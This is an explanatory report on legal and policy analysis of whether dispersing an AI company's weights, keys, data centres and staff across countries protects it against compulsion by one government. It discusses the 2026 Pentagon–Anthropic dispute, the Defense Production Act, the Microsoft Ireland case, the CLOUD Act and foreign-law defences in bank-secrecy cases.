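# Spreading an AI company across countries to resist compulsion by any one government

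## What dispersal is meant to prevent and how governments compel companies

Dispersal means placing an AI company's model weights, cryptographic keys, data centres, staff or governing bodies in several countries to limit what any one government can force the company to do. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across countries to make expropriation harder. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed dividing keys among people in several countries. The home state is the country where the company is incorporated and its leadership is based. Any other country where it keeps assets, staff or a governing body is a host state. Compulsion covers legal orders, penalties, seizures and threats.

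A dispute in February 2026 between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, shows the kind of order that dispersal is meant to prevent. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise Hegseth would invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the President direct private industry for national defence (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). According to a senior official cited in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), the aim was to make Anthropic adapt its model to military needs without any safeguards.

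Anthropic would probably have gained little protection by encrypting Claude's weights, giving some of the keys to people in Switzerland and Japan, and answering that it therefore could not comply. Claude was already running in American data centres, and whoever operates a running model has already unlocked its weights. The Pentagon could also hurt the company in ways that had nothing to do with keys, and by the Friday it had chosen one of them.

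### Four demands

A government may demand that a company hand over something such as a copy of the weights, a customer's records, or a key. Handing it over is a single act that nobody can reliably reverse, since a government with a copy of the weights can keep it after the dispute ends.

A government may demand that the company use or alter its model for the state. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic was such a demand, and Rozenshtein points out that it could have meant two things. The government might have wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits, or it might have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the safeguards from the model itself. Retraining takes engineers, training code and computing power.

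A government may demand that the company stop a service, for everyone or for some customers. This demand depends least on the company's cooperation, because the government can often get the same result by cutting off power, chips or payments.

Finally, a government may demand that the owners hand over ownership. If it holds enough shares to appoint the directors, it can give the other three orders as the company's management.

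### What a company can place abroad

Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training. They are stored in large files that are easy to copy, and anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model. Keeping a second copy in another country helps against shutdown or destruction, but it doesn't stop the home government from taking a copy it can reach. To resist a demand for the weights, the company would have to remove the copy at home or make it unreadable.

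A company can encrypt its stored files so that they are unreadable without a key, which is a short secret number. In a threshold scheme, the company divides the key among *n* keyholders so that any *t* of them can use it together, but fewer cannot. Keys can also authorise changes if the company builds its systems to reject any software update that lacks enough signatures. Chips ordinarily compute on decrypted weights, so a divided key protects the stored files and the model's next start-up much better than it protects a model that is already running.

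Data centres hold the chips on which the company trains and runs its models. Nobody can move a data centre during a dispute, so its location determines which country's police can enter it. Staff matter most when a government demands changes to a model, since retraining and repair depend on people who know the code and the equipment. Keeping staff out of a government's reach gives less protection once the model's weights have been taken, because outsiders who hold the weights can often train away the safeguards at modest cost. Governing bodies (a board, a trust, a foundation) decide who may instruct the staff. Placing one abroad changes who can lawfully agree to a government's demands, but it does not move the data centres.

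### Rules, courts and police

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into the powers to make rules, to judge and to enforce. The power to make rules extends furthest, because a state can legislate for its own citizens and companies wherever they act, and often for foreign conduct that has effects at home. The power to judge requires some link between the court and the party, such as incorporation or regular business in the country. The power to enforce, such as by searching a building, seizing a server or arresting someone, normally ends at the border unless the other state consents. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated that limit in the *Lotus* case of 1927.

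Dispersal relies on the limit to a state's power to enforce its orders outside its borders. That limit is easy to overrate because a court seldom has to send anyone abroad. It can order a person within its reach to retrieve what it wants, and fine or jail that person for refusing. In practice, a state's power to compel a company depends on its leverage over that company, which has six main sources.

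Territory is the most obvious source of a government's power over a company. Police can seize servers, offices and bank accounts on their own soil without the company's help. The state where a company is incorporated also has power over it wherever its assets are kept, because that state's law creates the company, defines its directors' powers and can dissolve it. This power extends to foreign subsidiaries, since a parent that appoints a subsidiary's directors can usually obtain what the subsidiary has. US courts ask whether a company has "possession, custody or control" of a thing, wherever it is stored.

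A government can also pressure a company through people within its reach. A director, engineer or keyholder who lives in a country, or passes through one of its airports, can face arrest there. Rozenshtein notes that the Defense Production Act carries criminal penalties, and expects that a company would therefore comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order.

A state can also close its market to a company, and the US government used this leverage in February. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials at the meeting with Amodei threatened both to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Act. By Friday, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the threat to invoke the Act and gone ahead with the designation and a government-wide ban. Keeping keys in Switzerland would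 not have prevented any of this. Courts have since ruled both ways on the designation. In August, Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Northern California had found it to be unlawful retaliation. A month later, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that an appeals court had upheld it.

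The last way a government can compel an AI company is through its suppliers. AI companies rent computing from cloud providers and depend on a few chip designers. A government with power over those firms can give orders to them instead of the AI company.

### The main US powers

Most leading AI companies outside China are based in the United States, so its powers to compel companies matter most. The table lists each power and the demands the government could use it to enforce.

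| Power | What it allows | Demands it can serve |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoenas and warrants | A subpoena orders someone to produce records or testify; a warrant lets officers search for evidence and seize it | Hand something over |
| Defense Production Act | The President can put defence orders first in the queue, make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities | Use the model for the state; with more legal doubt, alter it or hand it over |
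| Emergency economic powers | After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the President can block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest | Stop a service, chiefly to foreign customers or partners |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department can require a licence before technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals at home | Stop a service abroad or to foreign nationals |
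| Taking property with compensation | The government acquires property for public use and pays for it | Surrender ownership; hand something over |

Dispersal can enlarge two of these powers. Emergency economic powers apply to property in which a foreign party has an interest, and a foreign foundation or shareholder may create such an interest where none existed. Sending weights to a vault overseas can be an export that needs a licence. The US government used an export order against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

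The Defense Production Act comes closest to the February demand, but how far it reaches is unsettled. Under the routine priority power in Title I, the government buys what everyone else can buy but gets it first. Under a much broader power in the same title, the President can require companies to accept contracts and can allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President thinks necessary. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

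The government's case depends largely on whether it is asking for an existing product or a new one. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without contractual limits is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude without them to anyone. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government on this point.

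Retraining looks more like a new product, which weakens the government's case, though the Act does define "services" to include developing a critical technology item. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, but the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a gap-filling procedural statute, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel. A company might also argue that training decisions are protected speech, a question the Supreme Court has not settled. An order for the weights themselves would probably face the new-product objection too, since Anthropic sells access to Claude rather than copies of it. The original Act included a power to requisition property outright, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

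As of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire on 11 December. The President signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September (GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*) that moved the expiry from 30 September (Congressional Record, 2026). Four provisions have no expiry date, but the Title I power to compel is not among them (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). A company would be rash to count on a lapse, because when the Act lapsed in October 2025, Congress revived it the next month. A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and confine the Title I priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That condition might restrain a president less than it seems to, because the President declares national emergencies. A House committee approved the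 bill 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August (Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

Whatever happens to the Act, the government can still take property if it pays for it. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", and Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that it puts little other limit on what the government may take, including corporate stock. If the President acted alone, shareholders could object that the seizure needed approval from Congress. Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing describe one share, controlled by a trust, that appoints a majority of the board, and another, owned by a founders' company, that carries 50.1% of the votes. Neither has any claim on the company's economic value. Porcaro argues that by seizing only those two shares, the government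 would gain control of a company with a target valuation of $1.4 trillion and might owe far less than that. He concedes that the approach is novel and that a court might be sceptical. Moving weights or servers abroad would not put the shares out of the government's reach, because they exist under American corporate law.

The legal merits may also matter less than they seem to. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour, and that other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

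### Three aims that conflict

People who favour dispersal have different aims. One is to prevent a government that seizes everything within its borders from running or copying the model. Another is to give people in other countries a veto over releasing or altering the model. A third is to keep a service running when one government tries to shut it down.

A threshold scheme could place each of *n* keyholders in a different country and require *t* of them to unlock the weights. A government would then have to persuade or coerce *t* keyholders to unlock the weights, but could keep them locked by stopping *n* − *t* + 1. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising the threshold by one makes unlocking harder by one keyholder and blocking easier by one. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, either goal takes three people. With a threshold of five, a government needs all five keyholders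 to unlock the weights, but any of the five host governments can keep the model from restarting by detaining the keyholder who lives there.

Foreign keyholders who can veto a forced removal of safeguards can also block an urgent security repair, and the scheme provides no way to distinguish a coerced request from an honest one. Keeping a service running requires nearly the opposite of denying access. The company needs working copies abroad that are already unlocked, with staff who can operate them when headquarters stops responding, and each copy is exposed to compulsion by the state that hosts it.

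## The Microsoft Ireland case, the CLOUD Act and data stored abroad

Between 2013 and 2018, Microsoft and the US government fought over whether an American company must hand over a customer's emails that it stores in another country. Microsoft won on appeal in 2016, and Congress changed the law less than two years later. Microsoft had stored the emails in Ireland to make its service faster, not to escape American law. But the judges had to decide whether an order served on a company at home reaches what it keeps abroad, and much of the argument for dispersing an AI company depends on that question.

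### From the warrant to the Supreme Court

On 4 December 2013, a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of an MSN email account after finding probable cause to believe that someone was using it for drug trafficking. The government relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute that restricts when email and online storage providers may disclose customers' messages and sets the conditions under which the government can compel disclosure. The government served the warrant on Microsoft at the company's headquarters in Redmond, Washington.

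Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States, but the emails were in Dublin, in a data centre run by a wholly owned subsidiary. The Second Circuit's later appeal ruling, *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), describes how they got there. Microsoft's system took the country that each customer entered at sign-up, without checking it, and assigned the account to a nearby data centre. After moving an account to Dublin, it deleted the messages from its American servers. Microsoft staff in California and Washington state could still retrieve them with a database tool that could collect messages from any of the company's servers. Microsoft asked the magistrate judge, James Francis, to quash the part of the warrant that covered the emails.

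Magistrate Judge James Francis refused to quash the warrant against Microsoft in April 2014. *In the Matter of a Warrant to Search a Certain E-Mail Account* (Francis, 2014) described the order as a hybrid. The government obtains it like a search warrant, by showing probable cause to a judge, but carries it out like a subpoena, by serving it on a company whose staff then look for the material. Courts had long held that anyone who receives a subpoena must produce material in their possession, custody or control, wherever it is. Francis's main precedent was *Marc Rich* (1983), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, let an American grand jury demand a Swiss commodities trader's records from abroad.

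Francis also doubted that Congress could have wanted the result Microsoft asked for. A criminal could have escaped a warrant by falsely claiming to live abroad when opening an account. The government would then have had to ask the country where the data was stored for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty, a slow process in which that country can often refuse. Some countries have no such treaty with the United States. Francis also mentioned reports that Google had explored putting servers at sea, outside any country's territory.

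After a two-hour hearing in July 2014, Chief Judge Loretta Preska upheld the ruling from the bench. *Microsoft Loses Round in Fight Over Email Held in Irish Data Center* (Kakalia, 2014) reports that she called the issue "a question of control, not a question of the location". She relied heavily on a line of cases in which courts had made banks produce records from their foreign branches.

According to ITPro's *Microsoft in contempt of court for not handing over Dublin email details*, the two sides jointly asked for the contempt order that followed in September so that Microsoft could be sure of its right to appeal, and the court imposed no sanctions while the appeal went ahead. Microsoft therefore never faced the mounting fines that a court can use to force compliance.

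On 14 July 2016, a three-judge panel of the Second Circuit reversed the lower court and ordered it to quash the warrant as far as it covered the emails stored in Dublin. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. Under the Supreme Court's *Morrison* decision (2010), they first ask whether Congress meant the statute to apply abroad. If it did not, they identify the statute's "focus" and ask where the conduct relevant to that focus takes place. The government conceded the first question, so the panel had to decide the second. Judge Susan Carney, writing for the majority, concluded that the Stored Communications Act focused on the privacy of users' stored messages, and that Microsoft would invade that privacy in Dublin, where it would access the messages.

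In the Second Circuit's *Matter of Warrant to Search a Certain E-Mail Account* (2016), Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the result but called the case very close. He objected in a separate opinion that a customer's protection now depended on a private company's business decisions. Under the ruling, no warrant could make Microsoft produce emails stored in Ireland, even in a terrorism case, yet the company could bring them back to the United States whenever it chose. He urged Congress to write a more careful rule, which might depend on the customer's nationality or the seriousness of the crime.

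The government asked the full Second Circuit to rehear the case, but the eligible judges split four to four on 24 January 2017, which left the ruling in place. The Supreme Court then agreed to hear the case. Congress passed the CLOUD Act (the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) on 23 March 2018, before the justices had decided, and the government obtained a new warrant for the same emails under that law. On 17 April, the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) held that no live dispute remained and vacated the Second Circuit's judgment, so the 2016 ruling no longer binds any court.

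Microsoft's victory lasted about twenty months and rested entirely on the wording of a 1986 statute. Lynch wrote that nothing in the Constitution limits Congress's power to apply its laws to Americans or foreigners abroad, and Carney accepted that Congress could extend the warrant power to data in other countries. A company that relies on this kind of protection keeps it only as long as legislators leave the law unchanged.

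### Where does the search happen?

The government's best argument is that Microsoft's staff would have acted in the United States. An employee there would have run a query, collected the messages and passed them to federal agents, and no American would have gone to Ireland. Francis adopted the legal scholar Orin Kerr's view that data is searched when a person can see it, not when a computer copies it, which would place the search in the United States. Lynch noted that the Act uses the same wording for warrants, court orders and subpoenas, each of which allows the government to "require" a provider to "disclose" communications. That wording suggests an order to a person rather than a search of a building. Judge Dennis Jacobs, dissenting in the Second Circuit's *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017), wrote that if he can open his emails on his phone, then in an important sense they are in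 his pocket, wherever the provider keeps its servers.

Microsoft's best argument is that the intrusion happens when someone opens and copies private correspondence. The government can't avoid the limits on warrants by having a company do the search, because a private party that searches on the government's orders acts as its agent. The correspondence was stored in Dublin, under Irish jurisdiction, and the Irish government had told the court that it would consider a treaty request as quickly as possible.

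Carney's strongest reply to the dissenters was that if only the place of disclosure mattered, hardly any demand would count as foreign, however weak its connection to America, because the US government nearly always receives the data it demands inside the United States. A foreign government could use the same reasoning to make a company's local office retrieve an American's emails from a server in the United States. Jacobs also worried about foreign governments doing this, but thought it was a matter for Congress.

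The government described the mechanics better, while Microsoft had the better account of what Congress did in 1986, when few legislators could have imagined worldwide email storage. The mechanics matter more to a company considering dispersal, because Congress can rewrite an old statute, as it did here. In a footnote to her 2017 opinion, Carney stressed that Microsoft had chosen its storage locations for commercial reasons, and that nothing in the record suggested it had designed them to avoid producing data. That should worry a company considering dispersal, because moving its weights abroad to resist its own government would create evidence of that intent, probably in its board minutes and press releases.

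### Google's moving files

Unlike Microsoft, Google often could not tell the court where the data was stored. In August 2016 two magistrate judges in Pennsylvania issued warrants for Google accounts, one in a fraud investigation and the other in an investigation into stolen trade secrets. According to *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google* (Rueter, 2017), the account holders, the suspected crimes and the people exchanging the data were all in the United States, and the only foreign element was Google's storage.

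Google's network automatically moved some kinds of data between data centres to improve speed and reliability. It also split some files into pieces and stored them in several countries. Fragments of a single email attachment could be on different continents, according to the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google* (2017). The data might change countries after investigators applied for a warrant but before they served it. Google said that, for some services, it could not determine where a user's data was at a given moment.

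Before the Microsoft ruling, Google routinely produced data from its foreign servers in response to federal warrants. Afterwards it produced only data it could confirm was in the United States. The change affected many investigations, since Google was receiving more than 25,000 legal demands a year from federal, state and local authorities in criminal matters. Yahoo told the government that it would not even preserve data held abroad, as Judge José Cabranes noted in his dissent from the Second Circuit's refusal to rehear the Microsoft case.

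Under the Microsoft rule, investigators would usually ask the country holding the data for help. With Google's data, they might not know which country to ask, or might have to ask several, and the files could move before any country answered. Even a country that wanted to help might have found nothing useful in the local data centre. Only one Google team had authority to retrieve users' communications for legal demands, and everyone on it worked in the United States. A foreign order therefore could not reach the data, and an American warrant could not either, because the data was abroad. Cabranes warned that the police might never obtain such data, even with a treaty. When the Pennsylvania court asked how the government could get it, Google's lawyer suggested working to change the statute.

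On 3 February 2017, Magistrate Judge Thomas Rueter ordered Google to produce all the data sought. He reasoned that copying the files to California was not a seizure because it would not meaningfully interfere with the account holders' possession of them. As Li explains, Rueter held that the search would take place later, when FBI agents read the copies in Pennsylvania, and therefore on American soil. A district judge upheld the order that August. Neither judge had to follow the Second Circuit, whose rulings don't bind courts in Pennsylvania.

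Google's files were split into pieces, like a divided key, but this gave no comparable protection because Google's American staff could reassemble a file by themselves. The result might have been different if each retrieval had needed the consent of people in three other countries. But judges may respond to such a system as Rueter did. Faced with data that no government could otherwise obtain, he chose a reading of the law that allowed the United States to obtain it.

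### What the CLOUD Act changed

Congress settled the dispute by adding one section, 18 U.S.C. 2713, to the Stored Communications Act. It requires a provider to preserve or disclose a customer's communications and records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States (quoted in Justia's *United States v. Microsoft Corp*, 2018). The government still needs a warrant where it needed one before. *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (Daskal, 2026) complains that people have wrongly described the Act as a new surveillance power, when it left the standards for compelling data unchanged and made clear that the data's location is irrelevant.

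Congress also gave providers a narrow way to object, in 18 U.S.C. 2703(h). A provider can ask the court to modify or quash an order for the contents of communications if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither a "United States person" (chiefly a citizen or permanent resident) nor living in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The provider normally has 14 days to file, and the customer can't use this motion. The judge may grant it only after finding that disclosure would break the foreign law, that the customer is a foreigner living abroad, and that the interests of justice favour changing or cancelling the order. In weighing those interests, the judge considers, among other things, the importance of the evidence, the penalties the provider might face abroad, the customer's and the provider's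 ties to the United States, and whether investigators could get the evidence in time by another route.

A foreign government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement with the United States in force under the Act and gives providers similar rights to object. Daskal counted two agreements in March 2026, with the United Kingdom and Australia, while talks with the European Union and Canada had stalled. *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls those two relatively easy deals to strike. Ireland has no agreement, so Microsoft could not have used the statutory motion in the dispute that produced the Act. Partner countries must also remove legal barriers that would stop their own providers from answering American demands, so the motion is available mainly where a conflict of laws is least likely. For conflicts with other countries' laws,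 a company has to rely on comity, an older practice that Congress expressly left in place. Under comity, the judge weighs the foreign state's interests, but the company has no statutory right to relief.

The agreements mainly help foreign investigators. Without one, the Stored Communications Act forbids American providers to give the contents of messages directly to a foreign government, which must go through the treaty process and an American court instead. Under an agreement, British authorities can send orders straight to American companies. They may not target Americans, and their demands may not interfere with essential interests such as freedom of speech, according to Lawfare. The British agreement took effect on 3 October 2022, and the US government renewed it in November 2024. By October 2024 the United Kingdom had sent American providers 20,142 requests under it, according to *Whose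 Law Governs Canadian Data?*, a 2026 report from a Canadian policy series.

Salgado (2025), in *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*, considers the agreements' early results valuable and thinks easing the old restrictions can serve American interests. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* objects that the existing agreements give no rights or remedies to the people whose data is taken. An American company with customers abroad may now receive enforceable demands from both the British and American governments, and spreading its servers across countries does not reduce its exposure to either.

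### Working through the control test

Suppose an American AI company keeps European customers' conversations with its model in a Dublin data centre owned by an Irish subsidiary. The Act probably covers those conversations as customer communications. The government obtains a warrant in California and serves it on the parent. The court has power over the parent because it is incorporated and based in the United States. The parent must produce the conversations if it controls them, and it does if engineers in San Francisco can retrieve them, as Microsoft's staff could from their offices on the west coast.

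The company might therefore cut off its American staff's access, so that only employees in Dublin can open the files. Whether this puts the files beyond the reach of an American order could depend on how the court defines control. Courts in New York ask whether the recipient has the practical ability to obtain the material, as a parent company usually does with its subsidiary's files. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, asks whether the recipient has a legal right to obtain the material on demand. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), that court refused to make an American accounting firm produce files held by a Swiss firm in the same international network, because the American firm had no legal right to obtain them.

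An AI company can't easily put itself in the position of the two accounting firms, which were separate businesses, neither owning the other. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares can ordinarily demand its files through the directors it appoints. To lose control in the legal sense, the parent would have to give up much of its authority over the subsidiary. Technical barriers between offices would not be enough, and Microsoft's later promises to European cloud customers do not change the test. The subsidiary's directors might still object that Irish or European law forbids disclosure, but a court can find that the parent has control and then weigh that objection separately.

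The arrangement could also be reversed, with an Irish AI company that has an office in New York. Carney used a similar example in 2017 to show how far the dissenters' reasoning would extend. In it, an Irish citizen opened an account in Ireland with an Irish provider, which stored the messages there. Disclosure would break Irish law, and the treaty process was available. Under the dissenters' approach, an American warrant would still be valid because staff at the provider's American branch could open the messages. Carney thought this an absurd reading of the 1986 statute, but it is roughly the law under the CLOUD Act, because section 2713 depends on whether the provider controls the data and makes no exception for foreign providers.

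The government still has to show that an American court has power over the Irish company. An office in New York does not by itself give American courts power over everything a foreign company does, at least since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014). A connection between the investigation and the company's American business would help the government, and there will often be one if the company sells to Americans. In *Marc Rich*, the judges relied on the effects that a suspected tax evasion scheme had inside the United States.

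The result may also depend on how the company set up the New York office. A branch is part of the Irish company, so an order to the branch is an order to the company. A separately incorporated American subsidiary has to produce only what it controls itself, and a subsidiary can't normally give orders to its parent. But if the subsidiary's support engineers query the Dublin database every day, a court will probably find that it controls the data. If the subsidiary only sells subscriptions, the government would need jurisdiction over the parent. Moving a company's headquarters abroad can help against this kind of order, but the company would have to keep its American staff away from the data, which is hard for a business that does much of its engineering in California.

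### Weights are the company's own property

Section 2713 covers customers' communications and information about customers, so it applies to customers' emails but not to the weights of a company's general model. Because the company produced those weights in its own training runs and holds them for itself, a warrant under the Stored Communications Act can't make it hand them over.

There may be an exception when another company stores the weights. Many AI companies rent storage from large cloud providers, so the government could argue that the weights are a customer's stored files. It could then serve the cloud provider with a warrant for the weights, whichever country they were stored in, if it had probable cause to believe they were evidence of a crime. Justice Department policy favours asking a business for its own data before going to its cloud provider, and Daskal wants Congress to write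 such a policy into law. An AI company can also encrypt the weights before uploading them and keep the key, so that the provider can hand over only unreadable data.

Weights fall outside the CLOUD Act, but this gives the company little protection, because the control test is much older than the Act and also applies to ordinary legal tools.

| Tool | Who can use it | What the demand must relate to |
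|---|---|---|
| Grand jury subpoena | Federal prosecutors | A criminal investigation |
| Request for documents in a civil case | Any party to the lawsuit, including the government | A claim or defence in the case |
| Agency subpoena or civil investigative demand | Agencies that Congress has given the power, such as the Federal Trade Commission | An inquiry within the agency's authority |

Federal rules for civil cases require parties to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control," whatever medium it is stored in. Courts apply the same test to subpoenas. In a 1968 case about bank records in Frankfurt, the Second Circuit held that a court with power over a person can order that person to produce documents from abroad. Lynch cited that case among several others. By contrast, agents carry out an ordinary search warrant themselves, and it reaches only servers in the United States and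 in a few places under American control.

Weights would probably have had less protection than emails even while Microsoft's victory stood. The Second Circuit left *Marc Rich* intact by distinguishing a company asked for its own records from Microsoft, which was looking after messages in which its customers had a privacy interest. An AI company's weights are its own, like the records of the Swiss trader in *Marc Rich*. No customer has a privacy interest in them, so the company couldn't have used the argument that won in 2016.

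These tools have limits. A prosecutor would have to explain what the weights could prove, and an agency would need an inquiry to which they were relevant. The company could ask for a protective order, since weights are among its most valuable trade secrets. In software disputes, judges often let experts examine source code on an isolated computer instead of giving the other side a copy, and they could do the same with weights. A subpoena also does not entitle the government to run a model for its own purposes. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic provide a working model on different terms, which it could not have obtained by subpoena.

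If a court orders the company to produce its weights, the company's best defence may be that it cannot comply, because courts do not hold a party in contempt for failing to do something impossible. But the company has to prove that it cannot obtain the weights, and judges commonly reject the defence when a party has made itself unable to comply in order to avoid an order. A company that gave independent people abroad control of its weights years before any dispute would have a better argument than one that did so after prosecutors contacted it. In either case, a judge would want to know whether those people were really independent and whether the company had some way to persuade them to hand over the weights.

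## When one country orders what another forbids

A company that can hand over its weights might still refuse on the ground that doing so would be a crime in the country where it stores them. An American AI company with weights in France could tell a judge in California that French prosecutors would charge its staff if it obeyed. The judge might then cancel the order, or tell the government to ask France for help. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer who cannot give way is in a stronger position than one who merely does not want to.

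A foreign law that forbids compliance helps a company resist an order at home only if the company fears the foreign penalty more than the domestic one and the judge finds that fear reasonable. The judge can also raise the fine for refusing, but a statute usually fixes the foreign penalty in advance. Banks have tested this argument the most, because many keep records in countries that punish breaches of bank secrecy.

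### Foreign law as an excuse

The leading American case concerned assets worth more than $100 million that the US government seized during the Second World War because it believed they belonged to the German firm I.G. Farben. They included about 90% of the shares of an American company, General Aniline & Film. In 1948 a Swiss holding company, Interhandel, sued as a national of a neutral country to recover the assets. The government suspected that Interhandel was a front for I.G. Farben and asked for the records of Interhandel's Swiss bank. The trial judge found that Interhandel controlled the records and ordered it to produce them.

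On 15 June 1950, two weeks before the deadline, the Swiss Federal Attorney seized the records, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Societe Internationale, Etc. v. McGranery* (1953). The bank kept the papers but could no longer pass them on, because the attorney believed disclosure would break Swiss laws on economic espionage and bank secrecy. Over the next few years, Interhandel collected waivers from the bank's customers and permissions from the Swiss government, and obtained more than 190,000 documents. It also proposed that a neutral expert, possibly an American, inspect the bank's files and identify the relevant ones. The Swiss government approved the plan, but the trial judge refused to consider it and dismissed the lawsuit.

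In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Interhandel to produce records despite Swiss law, but reversed the dismissal of its case because the company had tried in good faith to comply and had failed through no fault of its own. Swiss law did not deprive Interhandel of "control" over the records. The justices reasoned that the opposite ruling would have led people to put American assets in the hands of owners whose governments guaranteed secrecy. Interhandel was also well placed to ask its own government to relent. The justices considered fear of prosecution a weighty excuse, even when the prosecutor was foreign, but added that the missing records might still hurt Interhandel at trial.

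The government had argued that Interhandel acquired the shares partly to take advantage of Swiss secrecy, and so had "deliberately courted legal impediments" to producing the records. The lower courts had made no such finding, but the justices said that proof of it would bear heavily on whether dismissal was justified. This is a warning for anyone planning dispersal, because a company that moved its weights to Switzerland in order to cite Swiss law would fit the government's description.

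The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Société Nat. Ind. Aéro. v. U. S. Dist. Court* (1987), usually called *Aérospatiale*. A French light aircraft had crashed in Iowa in 1980, and the resulting lawsuits sought technical documents from its manufacturers, which the French state owned. The manufacturers replied that French law allowed them to supply evidence only through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which a court in one country asks the authorities in another to collect it. The Court treated the treaty as optional and declined to make litigants try it first, because that route could be slow, expensive and less certain to produce the evidence. Instead, judges should apply comity, or respect for other countries' laws and interests, case by case.

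A footnote listed five factors for judges to consider:

- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how far a refusal would harm important American interests, and how far compliance would harm those of the country where the information is

Lower courts often also consider the hardship the company would face and whether it has acted in good faith, although Brewer notes in a law journal comment that they have differed over which factors to use. In another footnote in *Aérospatiale*, the Supreme Court said that blocking statutes, which forbid companies to comply with certain foreign orders, do not take away an American court's power to order production. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for four justices, would have gone further in France's favour. He wanted courts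 to presume that litigants should use the treaty first, partly because he doubted that judges could weigh their own country's interests fairly against another's.

Most of the factors would count against an American company that trained a model in California and later moved its weights to Zurich. A request for the weights would cover one specific set of files, which originated in the United States. If the investigation concerned what the model could do, no other evidence would be as good. The US government would probably cite national security, while Switzerland might have little at stake beyond a general interest in its own laws. The company would have a better case if it had trained the model in Switzerland, with Swiss staff, for reasons unrelated to avoiding American orders.

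### Fines, good faith and the foreign state's resolve

In 1983 an American grand jury investigating drug and tax offences subpoenaed the Miami office of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records held at some of its Caribbean branches, including one in the Cayman Islands, where disclosure was a crime. The bank delayed, and a federal judge in Florida fined it $25,000 a day. The fines reached $1,825,000, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld them in 1984. The judges found that the bank had not made a good-faith effort to find and produce the records, so it could not rely on the excuse that had saved Interhandel's lawsuit. In the summer of 1984 Britain, which handles the Cayman Islands' foreign relations, agreed to a special procedure for giving American prosecutors Cayman records in drug cases.

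The Swiss bank UBS had much stronger support from its government, though the government's resolve varied. In February 2009 UBS agreed to pay $780 million to settle American charges that it had helped clients evade tax. Swiss law made breaching bank secrecy a crime, but the Swiss financial regulator ordered UBS to hand over the names of about 250 clients because it feared an American indictment could destroy the bank. A day later the US government sued for information on as many as 52,000 accounts. This time the Swiss government told the American court that it would seize the data if necessary to stop UBS from complying. In August the two governments settled on about 4,450 accounts, which Switzerland would process under a tax treaty. A Swiss court ruled the following January that the agreement lacked a sufficient legal basis, so the Swiss parliament approved it.

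Swiss resistance therefore reduced the demand by more than 90%, the best result any of these banks achieved. But Switzerland was willing to give up some of the bank's clients to save the bank. A country that hosts an AI company's weights might make a similar choice if it depended on the American market or on American troops.

In 2019 three Chinese banks tried the same defence in an investigation into a Hong Kong company suspected of moving more than $100 million for a North Korean bank. China's justice ministry told the American court that the banks could not lawfully hand over the records directly and that investigators should request them through the treaty between the two countries. Chief Judge Beryl Howell doubted that a treaty request would work, given how China had handled earlier ones. She held the banks in contempt and fined each $50,000 a day, though the fines did not run during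 the appeal. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld her decision that July. One of the banks had no American branch, but it handled dollars through accounts at American banks, and US officials could order those accounts closed if it refused to comply.

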